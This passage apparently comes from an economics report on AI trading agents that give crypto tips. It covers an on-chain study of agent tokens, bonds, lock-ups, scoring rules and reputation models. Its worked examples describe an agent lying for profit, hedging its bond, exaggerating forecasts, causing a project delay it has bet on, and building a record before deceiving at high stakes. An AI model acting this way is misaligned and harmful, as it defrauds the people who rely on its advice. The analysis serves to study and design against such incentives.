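The treasuries mostly held other tokens, while the public held the agents' own, so these totals don't show that the agents' gains came from their followers' losses. Truth Terminal's treasury, for instance, lost money while holders of its token were ahead by $24.1 million overall. The treasuries' profit is also tiny compared with the amounts that holders won and lost. The figures imply that winning wallets gained about $2.2 billion and losing ones lost about $2.4 billion.

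One project, Aiccelerate DAO, accounts for $166 million of the $191.7 million net loss. Its 9,982 holders, about 1% of the total, lost an average of $16,614 each. One of those wallets was down $56.7 million.

Losses that large may be overstated, because the method counts any token that arrives in a wallet as a purchase at that day's price. The data don't distinguish purchases from gifts or newly created tokens. A founder who received free tokens at the peak would therefore appear to have lost a fortune when the price collapsed. The median holder lost much less, from nothing to about $30 depending on the project.

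#### Why losses don't prove slanted advice

The agents' tokens fell by 93% on average from their highest prices. Solana's own currency fell by 54% from peak to trough over the study period, so a wider slump probably caused part of the decline. People can lose money on a token whose promoter believed in it, and many buyers may never have read anything the agent wrote.

Yu and colleagues measured trades and prices, not messages. Evidence of a pump and dump would have to show an agent praising a token while wallets that belonged to the agent or its operator sold it, along with some sign that the praise was false or exaggerated. The concentration of gains among a few wallets is consistent with insiders selling to latecomers, but early buyers with no connection to the project would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues compare the distribution of gains to that of Ponzi schemes but explicitly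 decline to accuse the platforms of engineering losses.

#### Whether the agents acted on their own

It is also unclear how much of this behavior came from AI. The researchers picked ten projects to represent the wider field, and only three of them actively traded pooled money. Four of the ten had public wallets, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started the transactions.

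In interviews, the ElizaOS developers said language models can't trade well without human insight. The team behind Virtuals, a platform on which people have launched over 17,000 agents, including AIXBT, said few of these agents could do advanced trading and most were basic connections to existing software services.

If a person decides what an agent buys or when it posts, its tips may reflect that person's stake.

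## Can an agent earn belief by putting its own money at risk?

A follower could ask an adviser to risk some of its own money, so that the adviser also loses money if the advice is bad. This makes the advice more believable only if the risk deters dishonest or ignorant advisers more than honest ones. AI agents can often appear to take this risk while bearing little of it, because the money may be hedged, borrowed or somebody else's.

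### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can tell more productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. In his example, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2. Education doesn't change what they produce, but reaching level y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so getting the education raises an applicant's pay by 1. The less productive applicants won't get it if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones still will if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly.

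If education cost both groups the same, it would be worthwhile for everyone or for no one, and the employer could not use it to tell the groups apart. A signal therefore has to cost the two groups different amounts, and a high cost alone is not enough. For example, an adviser that publicly destroys $1,000 may show only that it had the money.

Spence also notes that a signal can reveal one ability and not another, because its cost may vary with only one of them. A signal that screens out ignorant advisers may therefore not screen out liars.

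### Posting a bond

Suppose an agent gains 100 when followers believe its tip, and forfeits a bond if the tip proves wrong. An honest, well-informed agent is right 80% of the time, and an agent that guesses is right 50% of the time. An informed agent that says the opposite of what it believes is right 20% of the time, but it gains 300 from the lie, perhaps because the issuer of a bad token pays more for a recommendation. The table shows what each agent earns on average.

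| Bond | Honest and informed | Guesser | Informed liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 250 | 50 | −25 | 100 |
| 350 | 30 | −75 | 20 |
| 400 | 20 | −100 | −20 |
| 550 | −10 | −175 | −140 |

A bond above 200 deters the guesser, because it would forfeit the bond half the time. At 250, lying still pays twice as much as honesty. Lying earns an extra 200 but raises the chance of forfeiting the bond by 60 percentage points, so honesty pays better only when the bond is above about 333. Above 500, the honest agent also drops out, because it would lose the bond one time in five.

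To set the bond between 333 and 500, a follower has to know roughly what a lie would earn. If it would earn 400 or more, no bond works, because any bond big enough to deter lying also deters honest advice. Bonds also work badly for uncertain subjects. If an informed agent were right only 60% of the time, honest advice would become unprofitable at a bond of 250, while lying would stay profitable until the bond reached 500.

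Honest agents pay a lot for this credibility. With a bond of 400, an honest agent expects to forfeit 80 of the 100 it gains. Locking up the bond for a year costs the remaining 20 if the money could have earned 5% elsewhere. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, find a similar tradeoff in a model of agents that can cheat customers and start again under a new identity. Larger stakes can discourage cheating, but they can also make honest work more expensive and change how much effort an honest agent puts in.

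A bond also affects which tips an honest agent gives. With 400 at stake, a tip is worth giving only if the agent is more than 75% sure of it. The agent would keep quiet about a token with a 30% chance of rising tenfold, though followers might want to know about it. It could safely predict things that everybody already expects. A forecast of "70% likely" is also hard to judge from one outcome. Paying the agent by a scoring rule avoids this problem.

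### Keeping a share of the project

An owner can also show confidence in a risky asset by keeping it instead of selling it. Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, describe an entrepreneur who knows how good a project is and wants outsiders to invest in it. Every entrepreneur would claim that their project is good, but keeping a large share ties up much of their wealth in one venture, when selling more and diversifying would be safer. That risk is more worth taking when the project is good, so investors can treat the share the entrepreneur keeps as a sign of quality.

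Leland and Pyle solve one case in full. With an interest rate of zero, the market value of the project is

V = K + bZ[−ln(1 − α) − α]

where K is what the project costs, α is the fraction the owner keeps, b is the owner's aversion to risk, and Z is the project's specific risk, meaning the part unrelated to the wider market. If K and bZ are both 100, investors value the project at about 104 when the owner keeps a quarter of it, 119 when the owner keeps half and 240 when the owner keeps 90%.

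The owner has to bear risk to send the signal. Leland and Pyle prove that, under normal conditions, owners invest more in their own projects than they would if they could show investors what they know. If either b or Z is zero, the formula gives K regardless of the fraction the owner keeps. Keeping the asset then has no downside for the owner, so investors learn nothing from it.

This is a problem for AI agents. A program isn't risk-averse unless its training, instructions or operator make it so. An operator might also run a hundred agents that each hold a different token. Each wallet would look dangerously undiversified, even though the operator's combined holdings would be fairly safe.

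The evidence from companies selling shares for the first time is mixed. Downes and Heinkel found that firms were worth more when insiders kept more of the shares, as signaling theory predicts. But Ritter, in *Signaling and the Valuation of Unseasoned New Issues*, offers two other explanations, one based on insiders' incentives and the other on their wealth. Ritter's tests gave ambiguous results for signaling but supported the incentive explanation, in which owners with more at stake run their companies better. The incentive explanation wouldn't apply to an adviser that holds a token but has no influence over the project behind it.

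### Lock-ups

In Leland and Pyle's model, the owner sells shares only once. *The Informational Content of Initial Public Offerings* (Gale and Stiglitz, 1989) lets the owner sell again later. If keeping shares at first convinces investors that a project is good, the owner of a bad project can also keep shares and then sell them at a high price. When the price is unlikely to change much between the two sales, waiting carries little risk, so owners of good and bad projects sell the same amount at first and investors learn nothing from it. When the price risk is large, the amounts sold at first can reveal which projects are good, but there is always another equilibrium in which the first sale reveals less, the owners of good projects are better off, and the others are no worse off.

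A holding that an agent can sell at any time may therefore show belief in the asset, but it also gives the agent a reason to promote it. The agent with 10,000 tokens made about $2,000 when the price rose by 20 cents. With 100,000 tokens, it would look more committed, but it could also gain up to ten times as much by exaggerating.

A lock-up can stop an agent from profiting by selling after its tip raises the price. Suppose a token is equally likely to turn out to be worth 1 or 0, and its price rises to 0.8 when followers believe a favorable tip. The agent has to buy tokens at 0.8 and can't sell or hedge them until their value is known. An honest agent with an 80% reliable signal breaks even on these tokens on average. An agent that is only guessing loses an average of 0.3 on each, because their expected value is 0.5, and an agent that lies about an equally reliable bad signal loses 0.6.

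If the agents gain as much from being believed as in the bond example, locking up more than 333 tokens, at a cost of about 267, deters the guesser and makes honesty more profitable than lying. Unlike a large bond, a large lock-up doesn't drive out an honest agent that can afford it and doesn't mind the risk, since the agent's gains when it is right make up for its losses when it is wrong.

The details matter:

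- **Price.** If the agent buys at 0.5 before giving the tip, a guesser breaks even on the tokens, so no lock-up is big enough to deter it.
- **Choice.** Tokens that the agent was never free to sell show nothing about what it believes, although it can't pump and dump them either.
- **Length.** If the lock-up ends while followers still believe the tip, a liar can sell at 0.8. Gale and Stiglitz conclude that a promise not to sell isn't an effective signal by itself in their model, because waiting is equally costly for owners of good and bad projects.
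- **Hedging.** A liar that sells an equal number of tokens short at 0.8 from another account gains exactly what it loses on the locked ones.

Software on a blockchain can hold tokens until a set date, but only a trading ban on the operator's other accounts would prevent the operator from using them to hedge.

### Whose money is at risk

Bonds have the same weakness as lock-ups when the agent can *hedge*. Suppose the agent posts a bond of 400 and followers believe its tip. A prediction market then prices the chance that the tip is right at 80%, so a contract that pays 1 if the tip is wrong costs 0.20. The liar can insure the whole bond for 80 and keep 220 of its 300 gain. The guesser and the honest agent each keep 20 if they insure, which is no more than the honest agent would expect without insurance. The liar benefits most because the price of insurance reflects followers' trust in the tip.

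Borrowing can have a similar effect. If a lender would bear 350 of the 400 loss, the liar risks only 50 of its own money and expects a net gain of 260.

The stake may also be tiny compared with a *hidden gain*. If an agent posts $400 while its operator's fund holds a million of the tokens it recommends, a 20-cent rise is worth $200,000 to the fund. A similar mismatch is visible when an agent has a token that the public can buy. Yu and colleagues report that the treasury of Axelrod, a trading agent, never held more than $2,244, while its token reached a total value of $22.7 million. At that peak, a 1% rise in the token was worth about $227,000 to its holders, about 100 times what Axelrod could have lost by trading its whole treasury.

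A loss improves advice only if it falls on someone who can change the agent. An operator who loses money has a reason to fix the prompt or retrain the model. But if a frozen model runs with nobody monitoring its wallet, the forfeited money may in effect be nobody's loss, and the advice stays the same. If the agent's treasury belongs to people who bought its token, the agent may even be risking its followers' money.

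A bond helps against an agent that plans to disappear, because the agent can't take back money it has already locked up. Reputation is a weaker deterrent when an agent can easily abandon its name and take a new one, as in the model that Gatta and colleagues study.

An agent that posts a bond in its own token may risk much less than the bond's market price. Suppose an agent creates a million tokens, keeps 900,000 and sells the rest to the public. The tokens trade at 4 cents, so a bond of 10,000 from the agent's holding appears to be worth $400. If the agent forfeits the bond, the network destroys those tokens. As long as the total value of all the tokens stays at $40,000, each remaining token becomes slightly more valuable, and the agent's holding falls from $36,000 to about $35,960, a loss of only about $40. The agent may lose much more if the mistake makes people abandon the token, but then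 tokens paid to followers as compensation would also be worth little.

### Staking schemes in 2025 and 2026

Crypto markets call posting a bond *staking* and taking it away *slashing*. AI agents can stake tokens on Vanta, a trading market on Bittensor, a network that rewards participants with tokens. According to TAO Daily's *How Vanta (Subnet 8) Is Building the Infrastructure*, a largely promotional article, participants lock up the market's ALPHA token and can lose it for breaking rules or performing badly. Vanta has destroyed over 15,000 of these tokens. A planned service would let other people copy the most successful traders and agents, in effect making them advisers.

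The number of destroyed tokens doesn't show that the remaining traders are better informed. Destroying them also doesn't repay anyone who copied a bad trade. Some participants are firms that post collateral for many traders, so the person or agent choosing the trades may not bear the loss. A trader who keeps all the profits and has little of their own money at stake may do best by gambling.

Bittensor's *Registration collateral* describes a bond meant to discourage throwaway identities. A market on the network can lock up part of the price of joining, and participants recover it gradually as they earn rewards. If they quit, whatever they haven't recovered stays locked. This makes it expensive to keep starting over, but it favors accurate advisers only if the market rewards accuracy.

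The ERC-8004 standard, which lets AI agents register on Ethereum and similar blockchains, includes a plan for checkers who put up a stake and rerun an agent's work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026) counted over 170,000 registered agents by May 13, 2026, but the registry for recording these checks wasn't yet running on any of the three main blockchains they studied. Only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file listing at least one service. Even if checkers put up a stake, rerunning an agent with a slanted prompt would probably produce the same slanted advice. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity record link it to its operator, software version and wallet permissions, which would at least help followers see whose money is at stake.

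The most useful evidence on whether bonds select accurate sources comes from UMA, a service that settles bets on the prediction market Polymarket. After an event, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. Anyone can dispute the answer. If someone does, holders of UMA's token vote on it, and a proposer who was wrong loses the bond.

UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) compares proposers over three months. Thirty-seven accounts had each made at least 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Together they made 96% of all proposals and were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. Some of that gap exists because UMA chose the 37 partly for their accuracy in those same months. Still, the other accounts got about one answer in seven wrong even though they had a bond at stake, and these figures imply that they made about two-thirds of all errors.

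Many of the mistakes came from newcomers who didn't understand the process. A bond can't deter people who don't realize they are likely to be wrong. In some cases, other users encouraged newcomers to submit wrong answers and then disputed those answers for profit. The bonds gave these users a reason to offer bad advice.

In September 2025, Polymarket began restricting who could propose answers in some markets to accounts with good records, while keeping the bond. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. UMA later relaxed the requirement to five proposals with at least 95% accuracy, and 177 accounts qualified by November. The first-month figures suggest that past accuracy adds information a bond alone doesn't provide, but the mix of questions may have changed, and UMA had no comparison group.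 These proposers also report events that have already happened, which is usually much easier than forecasting a price.

UMA (2025) also runs an AI agent, the Optimistic Truth Bot, which publishes recommended answers to Polymarket questions but posts no bond. UMA compares the bot's answers with those of human proposers. This tests the bot's accuracy without putting money at risk, but it requires many questions whose answers soon become known.

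## Can payment for accuracy outweigh the agent's stake in the outcome?

A bond requires judging a tip right or wrong, which doesn't suit a forecast such as "60% likely". A *proper scoring rule* bases payment on both the forecast and the outcome, so that a forecaster with no other stake can't expect to earn more than it would by reporting the probability it believes. The rule is *strictly* proper if the forecaster expects to earn less from any other report.

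The quadratic score is an example. Let r be the reported probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The follower pays the adviser K × (1 − (x − r)²), so the adviser loses K times its squared error. If the adviser believes the probability is p, it expects a squared error of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report doesn't affect the last term, and the first is smallest when r = p, so honesty pays best.

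Under another strictly proper rule, the forecaster's payment is based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers train language models on this score. But that training rewards a model for predicting text, so it doesn't make the model's investment forecasts honest.

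### Adding a stake

Suppose the adviser also earns A times the probability it reports, perhaps because a higher forecast sells more of a product. Leaving out what it can't affect, its average payoff is Ar − K(r − p)². This is largest when A = 2K(r − p), so its best report is

r = p + A/(2K).

If the adviser's stake A is $100 and the accuracy payment K is $500, the adviser adds 10 percentage points, so it reports a true 60% as 70%. To cut the exaggeration to one point, the follower has to raise K to $5,000. Doubling K halves the exaggeration, but no payment removes it completely.

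To avoid handing over thousands of dollars each time, the follower could pay only the difference between the adviser's score and the score for a report of 50%. With K at $5,000, an adviser that reports 60% gains $450 if the event happens and loses $550 if it doesn't. If 60% is right, that averages a gain of $50. But an adviser that reports 100% and is wrong owes $3,750, so it needs enough money to cover that loss, as it would with a large bond. If the operator's fund stood to gain $200,000 as the forecast rose from 0% to 100%, K would have to be $10 million to keep the error to one percentage point.

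A follower who knows A and K can subtract the 10 points instead. The adviser has no reason to respond by exaggerating more, as it did in the Crawford-Sobel game, because each further point would lose it more in accuracy pay than it would gain from the stake. The correction fails near the top of the scale, where the adviser reports everything from 90% up as 100%.

The follower can also adjust the payment to offset the adviser's stake. For example, charging the adviser $1 for every percentage point it reports would exactly cancel a stake of $100. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops payments that offset an adviser's known interest in the follower's decision.

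Neither correction works if the stake is unknown. Suppose the adviser might gain $100 from a high forecast, gain $100 from a low one, or have no stake. With K at $500, an adviser who reports 70% could believe the probability is 60%, 80% or 70%, respectively.

### Prediction markets and outside interests

In a prediction market design by the economist Robin Hanson, the price serves as the market's probability. Each trader moves the price to a new value and later receives the new value's score minus the old one's. A trader who has no outside interest and trades only once does best by moving the price to its own probability.

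In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues study a trader who also gains from a high final price. In their motivating example, a health agency uses the market's forecast to decide how much flu vaccine to buy, so a drug company that sells the vaccine profits if the market predicts a bad flu season. After the company trades, a second trader with separate information and no outside interest sets the final probability.

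In one numerical example, the company's signal puts the chance of widespread flu at either 64% or 54%. If the company convinces the second trader that it saw the higher signal, the final probability rises by 10 points, which is worth 0.1 to the company. The table shows how much the company expects to lose in the market by making each report instead of an honest one.

| Company's report | Cost after the low signal | Cost after the high signal |
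|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0.021 | 0 |
| 74.7% | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| 82.7% | 0.220 | 0.100 |

A report of 64% isn't credible, because a company with the low signal would accept a loss of 0.021 to gain 0.1. Above 74.7%, that company would lose more by bluffing than it would gain, but a company with the high signal would still find it worthwhile to report up to 82.7%. In one equilibrium, the company reports 74.7% after the high signal and 54% after the low one. The second trader can then work out which signal the company saw, and the final price reflects everything both traders know. As with education in Spence's example, exaggeration reveals what the company knows because it costs the two types of company different amounts.

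Chen and colleagues prove that a credible report like this exists whenever the two traders' signals are independent. If the signals are dependent, it may not exist when bluffing is worth much more to a company with the low signal than credibility is worth to one with the high signal. Even when it exists, there can be other equilibria in which the company sometimes makes the same report after either signal.

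If the second trader doesn't know whether the company has an outside interest, some information is lost. A company without one would report 64% after the high signal. A company with one could copy that report after the low signal and lose only 0.021. Chen and colleagues prove that when the outside interest is large enough to make this bluff worthwhile, no equilibrium fully separates the two cases, even if everyone knows how likely the outside interest is. Uncertainty about outside interests is the more realistic assumption for an AI agent whose operator has undisclosed accounts.

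Experiments give some reason for optimism. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market in which Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid half the traders extra for higher prices. The other traders knew that some participants had this incentive, but not which ones, and were willing to trade at lower prices. The final prices were as accurate as when no one had the incentive. In a real market on the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members urging them to buy its contracts, but this affected the price only temporarily.

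These results may not carry over to markets with very wealthy traders. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that strictly limited how much each person could bet. It also cites research in which traders with enough money kept prices away from what the information justified for meaningful periods. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), later traders undo only part of a manipulation because some of them treat the manipulated price as information.

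### Forecasts that guide a decision

Payment for accuracy can give an adviser a stake it didn't have before. Suppose a company asks an adviser to forecast the success of two products and will launch the one with the better forecast. Product A has a 60% chance of success and product B has a 10% chance. The company pays by the quadratic score with K at $500, but it can score only the forecast for the product it launches.

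An honest adviser expects to earn $380, because the success of product A is hard to predict. If it instead claims that A has a 5% chance of success and B has a 10% chance, the company launches B and the adviser expects to earn $455. Its forecast for B is accurate, and nobody tests its forecast for A because the company doesn't launch A.

*Decision markets* have the same problem. A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each option, and the organizer cancels all bets on the options the decision-maker doesn't choose. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010, as Chen and colleagues summarize it, that if the decision-maker always picks the option with the highest reported chance of success, no scoring rule makes it strictly best for a forecaster to report honestly on every option.

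One solution is to choose at random some of the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* describes a method by Chen, Kash and colleagues in which every option has some chance of being chosen, and the decision-maker divides the score for the chosen option by that chance. If the company launches the less promising product 1% of the time, it multiplies the score for that product by 100. The adviser then has the same incentive to be accurate about both products. But the company sometimes has to launch a product it expects to fail, and with K at $500 it might then owe the adviser $50,000.

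Competition between advisers can avoid this cost. Hudson proves in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a decision-maker can reliably pick the best option if two or more advisers compete for a fixed total payment and the decision-maker uses the most favorable forecast for each option. Suppose each adviser receives its own score minus the other's. If one gives product A a 5% chance of success and the other honestly gives it 60%, the company launches A, and the first adviser loses about $151 to the second on average. Neither adviser can gain by steering the company toward a predictable failure, because that would make the other's forecast easier too.

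This wouldn't work if one operator ran both advisers. One adviser would gain whatever the other lost, so the operator would have no financial reason to care about accuracy.

### Making a forecast come true

Some advisers can affect the outcome directly. Suppose an AI agent helps run a software project and also forecasts whether it will finish on time. If the agent reports a 10% chance of finishing on time under the quadratic score with K at $500, it receives $495 if the project is late and $95 if it is on time. It could therefore gain $400 by causing a delay.

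*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) works out which proper scoring rules avoid rewarding this kind of sabotage. In this example, the company could add a $500 bonus for finishing on time. The bonus doesn't distort the forecast, because it is the same whatever the agent reports. An agent that reported 10% would receive $595 if the project was on time and $495 if it was late.

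The cost of removing forecasters' incentives to change the outcome rises with the number of forecasters, because each one who could cause a delay needs a reason not to. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, removing these incentives for n forecasters costs on the order of n times as much as a payment scheme that ignores them. A $500 accuracy bonus also won't stop an agent from causing a delay if its operator has bet $10,000 on one.

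Similar incentives arise in financial markets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies traders who influence the price that decides whether their bets pay off. In its model, the manipulators gain at the expense of uninformed traders in the prediction market, and prices in the underlying market become less informative. The paper cites news reports from July 2026 about a Stanford study that found signs of manipulation in Polymarket's bets on bitcoin.

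### When publication changes the outcome

A forecast can also change the outcome just by being published. Researchers call forecasts that do this *performative*. Most research on scoring rules assumes this doesn't happen, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

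Oesterheld and colleagues count a performative forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after taking the effect of publication into account. They call such a forecast a *fixed point*. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the actual probability becomes

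p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast affects the chance of a bank run, and the two are equal at the fixed points of 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are therefore both honest and receive the same average quadratic score, even though the 90% forecast is far worse for the bank.

But the adviser can do better than either by forecasting a run with certainty. This raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6% and lowers the adviser's average squared error from 0.09 to 0.054, the best score in the example. In the bank-deposit example at the start of the report, the adviser held a contract that paid if depositors fled. Here, payment for accuracy alone rewards the adviser for predicting a run.

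A forecast that influences its own outcome can be inaccurate even when the influence is modest. Suppose that raising the forecast for a token by 10 points makes the token 2 points more likely to rise, and that 80% is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces. Under the quadratic score, the adviser does best by reporting 90%, which makes the actual probability 82%. The more extreme forecast moves the outcome closer to certainty, which raises the adviser's expected score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

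Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a forecast has only two possible outcomes and its influence has a known limit, some scoring rule can bring the forecaster's best report as close as desired to an honest one. But the rule must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to an honest one.

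A developer can instead change how the AI system learns. The developer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, and trains the system toward that frequency as if the forecast had not influenced it. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to a fixed point, and the system never learns to choose forecasts for their effects. In the bank example, the process ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%. The forecasts become honest in both cases, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

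Prediction markets can also produce forecasts close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the price. A trader who can barely move the forecast gains little by trying to change the outcome. A single AI agent with a million followers has far more influence, so it could gain much more by trying.

### Paying a share of the result

The follower can give the adviser a share of the follower's gains instead of paying for accuracy. Suppose the product launch is worth $1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An adviser with a 10% share expects $60 from launching product A, which has a 60% chance of success, and $10 from launching B, which has a 10% chance, so it recommends A.

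Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment scheme makes it best for an adviser to give both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast, the scheme amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the result for whoever follows the advice. Selling shares at rising prices also reveals how good the adviser thinks its recommendation is. Suppose a company offers 1% shares of its profit, charging $10 for the first, $20 for the second, and so on. An adviser that expects the company to make a profit of $5,500 values each share at $55, so it buys five. The company learns that the adviser expects a profit between $5,000 and $6,000.

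The adviser must never be able to gain from the follower's failure. The payment also can't give the adviser a strict incentive to reveal anything about the recommended option's results beyond their average value. For example, also rewarding an accurate account of the option's risk would give the adviser a reason to recommend options whose risks were easy to describe.

The size of the adviser's share matters when research is costly. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, the follower doesn't know what the adviser's research costs. Suppose the research would improve the follower's result by $10,000. An adviser with a 10% share won't do research that costs $1,001, so the follower misses out on a net benefit of almost $9,000. If the adviser has a 90% share and the research is free, the follower gives away $9,000 unnecessarily. With a 50% share,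 the follower loses at most $5,000 in either case.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with one adviser, no other contract has as good a worst case as giving the adviser half of the result. With n advisers, each should get 1/(n + 1) of the result, so two advisers would get a third each. These shares are large, but smaller ones suffice if the follower knows that the research is cheap.

### Where a share fails

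The adviser and the follower may have different attitudes to risk. In the theorem, the adviser receives a share of the follower's utility (how much the follower values each result), but real contracts pay in money. Suppose a safe investment gains $1,000 for certain, and a risky one is equally likely to gain $6,000 or lose $3,000. A 10% share is worth $100 with the safe investment and $150 on average with the risky one. An operator that advises thousands of people on unrelated investments can spread the risk, so it may prefer the risky one, while a follower who can't afford to lose $3,000 would prefer the safe one.

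The problem is worse if the adviser shares gains but not losses. An investment that is equally likely to gain or lose $4,000 has an average return of zero, but a 10% share of the gains alone is worth $200 on average. The adviser would recommend it over a certain gain of $1,000, because its share of that would be only $100. An adviser that shares losses too may want to withdraw once its research shows that a bad result is likely.

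A larger stake elsewhere can outweigh a share of the customer's savings. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, the operator would need more than 18% of the customer's savings on the cheaper ticket to earn more than a 10% commission on the sponsored one.

An adviser can also hedge its share of a follower's gains and losses, just as it can hedge a bond or a lock-up. Suppose a follower buys 1,000 tokens and the adviser takes 10% of any gain or loss. The adviser can cancel its exposure by selling 100 tokens short through another account, and if it sells 200 short, it profits when the follower loses.

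Finally, some results are hard to measure. If an adviser talks a follower out of buying a token that then becomes worthless, the follower's account shows no gain to share, so the adviser would earn more by recommending a mediocre investment. The two could agree in advance to compare results with what the follower originally planned to buy, but the follower could then exaggerate how bad the original plan was.

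Retirement advice may take 30 years to prove good or bad, but paying an adviser a share of the profit based on next week's price rewards the adviser for moving that price. Some of what a follower wants, such as being able to withdraw savings in an emergency, may never show up as profit, so an adviser paid only from profit has no financial reason to protect it.

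## Is a good track record enough?

A follower who can't pay for accuracy or inspect the adviser's holdings can still check how its earlier tips turned out. An adviser that has been right for years is probably well informed. But a good record also makes a lie more profitable, because more people will act on what the adviser says.

### Honest until the stakes are high

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a follower who doesn't know an adviser's motives and can judge them only by the adviser's actions. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests conflict sharply with the follower's. According to *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), the enemy in Sobel's model first builds a reputation as a friend, then deceives the follower when it can gain the most.

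Suppose an adviser will give nine tips with $100 at stake on each, and then one with $10,000 at stake. It always knows the right answer, so a single lie exposes it. A hostile adviser can therefore take more by waiting for the last tip, because lying on a small one would gain it only $100 and lose its audience.

If half of all advisers are enemies and every enemy waits until the large tip to lie, the follower learns nothing from nine correct small tips. The adviser is still equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, so the large tip is no better than a coin toss. But a follower who knew this would ignore the large tip. Enemies would then gain nothing by waiting, so some would lie earlier. If half of the enemies lied on one of the small tips, an adviser with nine correct tips would have a two in three chance of being a friend.

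Mathevet and colleagues study an adviser that always wants the same action, such as a purchase. When its reputation is very high, it lies whenever the truth would discourage the follower, and the follower still does what it recommends. Following the advice can still be sensible. If 40% of tokens are sound, nine in ten advisers are honest, and the tenth recommends every token, then a recommended token is sound 87% of the time. In the study's computations, advisers with better reputations were, with rare exceptions, more likely to lie.

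Reputation restrains people. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) paired one adviser with five investors for 20 rounds. The adviser knew more about each project than the investors did and often earned more if everyone invested, even when the investors couldn't gain. Advisers typically avoided recommending projects that were certain to hurt the investors, though they still gave plenty of bad advice. Investors earned less with automated advisers that used the most profitable strategy for an adviser in a single round, and those automated advisers earned no more than the human ones.

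When Cooper and colleagues later moved advisers to new groups, the advisers had to bring their records with them. Investors could see these records and were less likely to follow advisers who had given more bad advice before.

### Honest mistakes provide cover

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to an adviser whose private information is sometimes wrong. In each round, an asset has one of two possible values, and the adviser receives a signal about which it is. The adviser makes an announcement and trades in amounts too small to move the price. Everyone then learns the asset's value and revises their opinion of the adviser before the next round. Some advisers are honest by assumption, and the others are opportunists who care about their profits over all the rounds.

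In the earlier example, the asset is worth 0 or 1 and the adviser's signal is right 80% of the time. Suppose followers think there is a 75% chance that the adviser is honest, and expect an opportunist to lie half the time. They then raise the price to 0.725 when the adviser announces good news and lower it to 0.275 when it announces bad news. An opportunist with a good signal could tell the truth, buy at 0.725 and expect to gain 0.075. If it announced bad news instead, it could buy at 0.275 and expect to gain 0.525, seven times as much.

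The lie will probably damage the adviser's reputation, but not by much. A wrong announcement lowers the chance that the adviser is honest from 75% to 55%. Two correct announcements in a row bring that chance back to about 75%. Even at 55%, the adviser's next announcement of good news would raise the price to 0.66.

In Sobel's model, a single lie proves that the adviser is an enemy, but when information is noisy, no number of mistakes proves this, because an honest adviser could have made the same ones. Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Still, an opportunist's reputation tends to fall if followers correctly estimate how often such advisers lie. Mathevet and colleagues cite a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson which implies that the adviser in the Mathevet model eventually loses its reputation for trustworthiness.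 But this may take longer than most followers can wait.

Benabou and Laroque suggest that restrictions on insiders' trading may be necessary when their honesty is hard to verify. Publishing each completed trade may not be enough. In Gelsomini's model in *Public Disclosure by ‘Small’ Traders*, a trader with no information can buy, disclose the purchase, and sell after others copy it. A US rule makes company officers and directors give up profits from reversing a trade within six months. The rule prevents the trick in Gelsomini's model but also discourages informed traders from making honest reversals that would correct the price.

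### How many tips it takes to catch a liar

An honest adviser with the 80% signal is right 80% of the time. One that lies in a tenth of its tips is right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Each correct tip multiplies the odds that the adviser is honest by 0.80/0.74, or 1.08, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.20/0.26, or 0.77. A follower who starts with even odds needs about 300 tips on average, or almost six years of weekly tips, to reach odds of 20 to 1 either way.

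The calculation also assumes that the tips are independent. If an agent recommended 300 tokens in one day and the whole market then rose, most of those tips would be right for the same reason.

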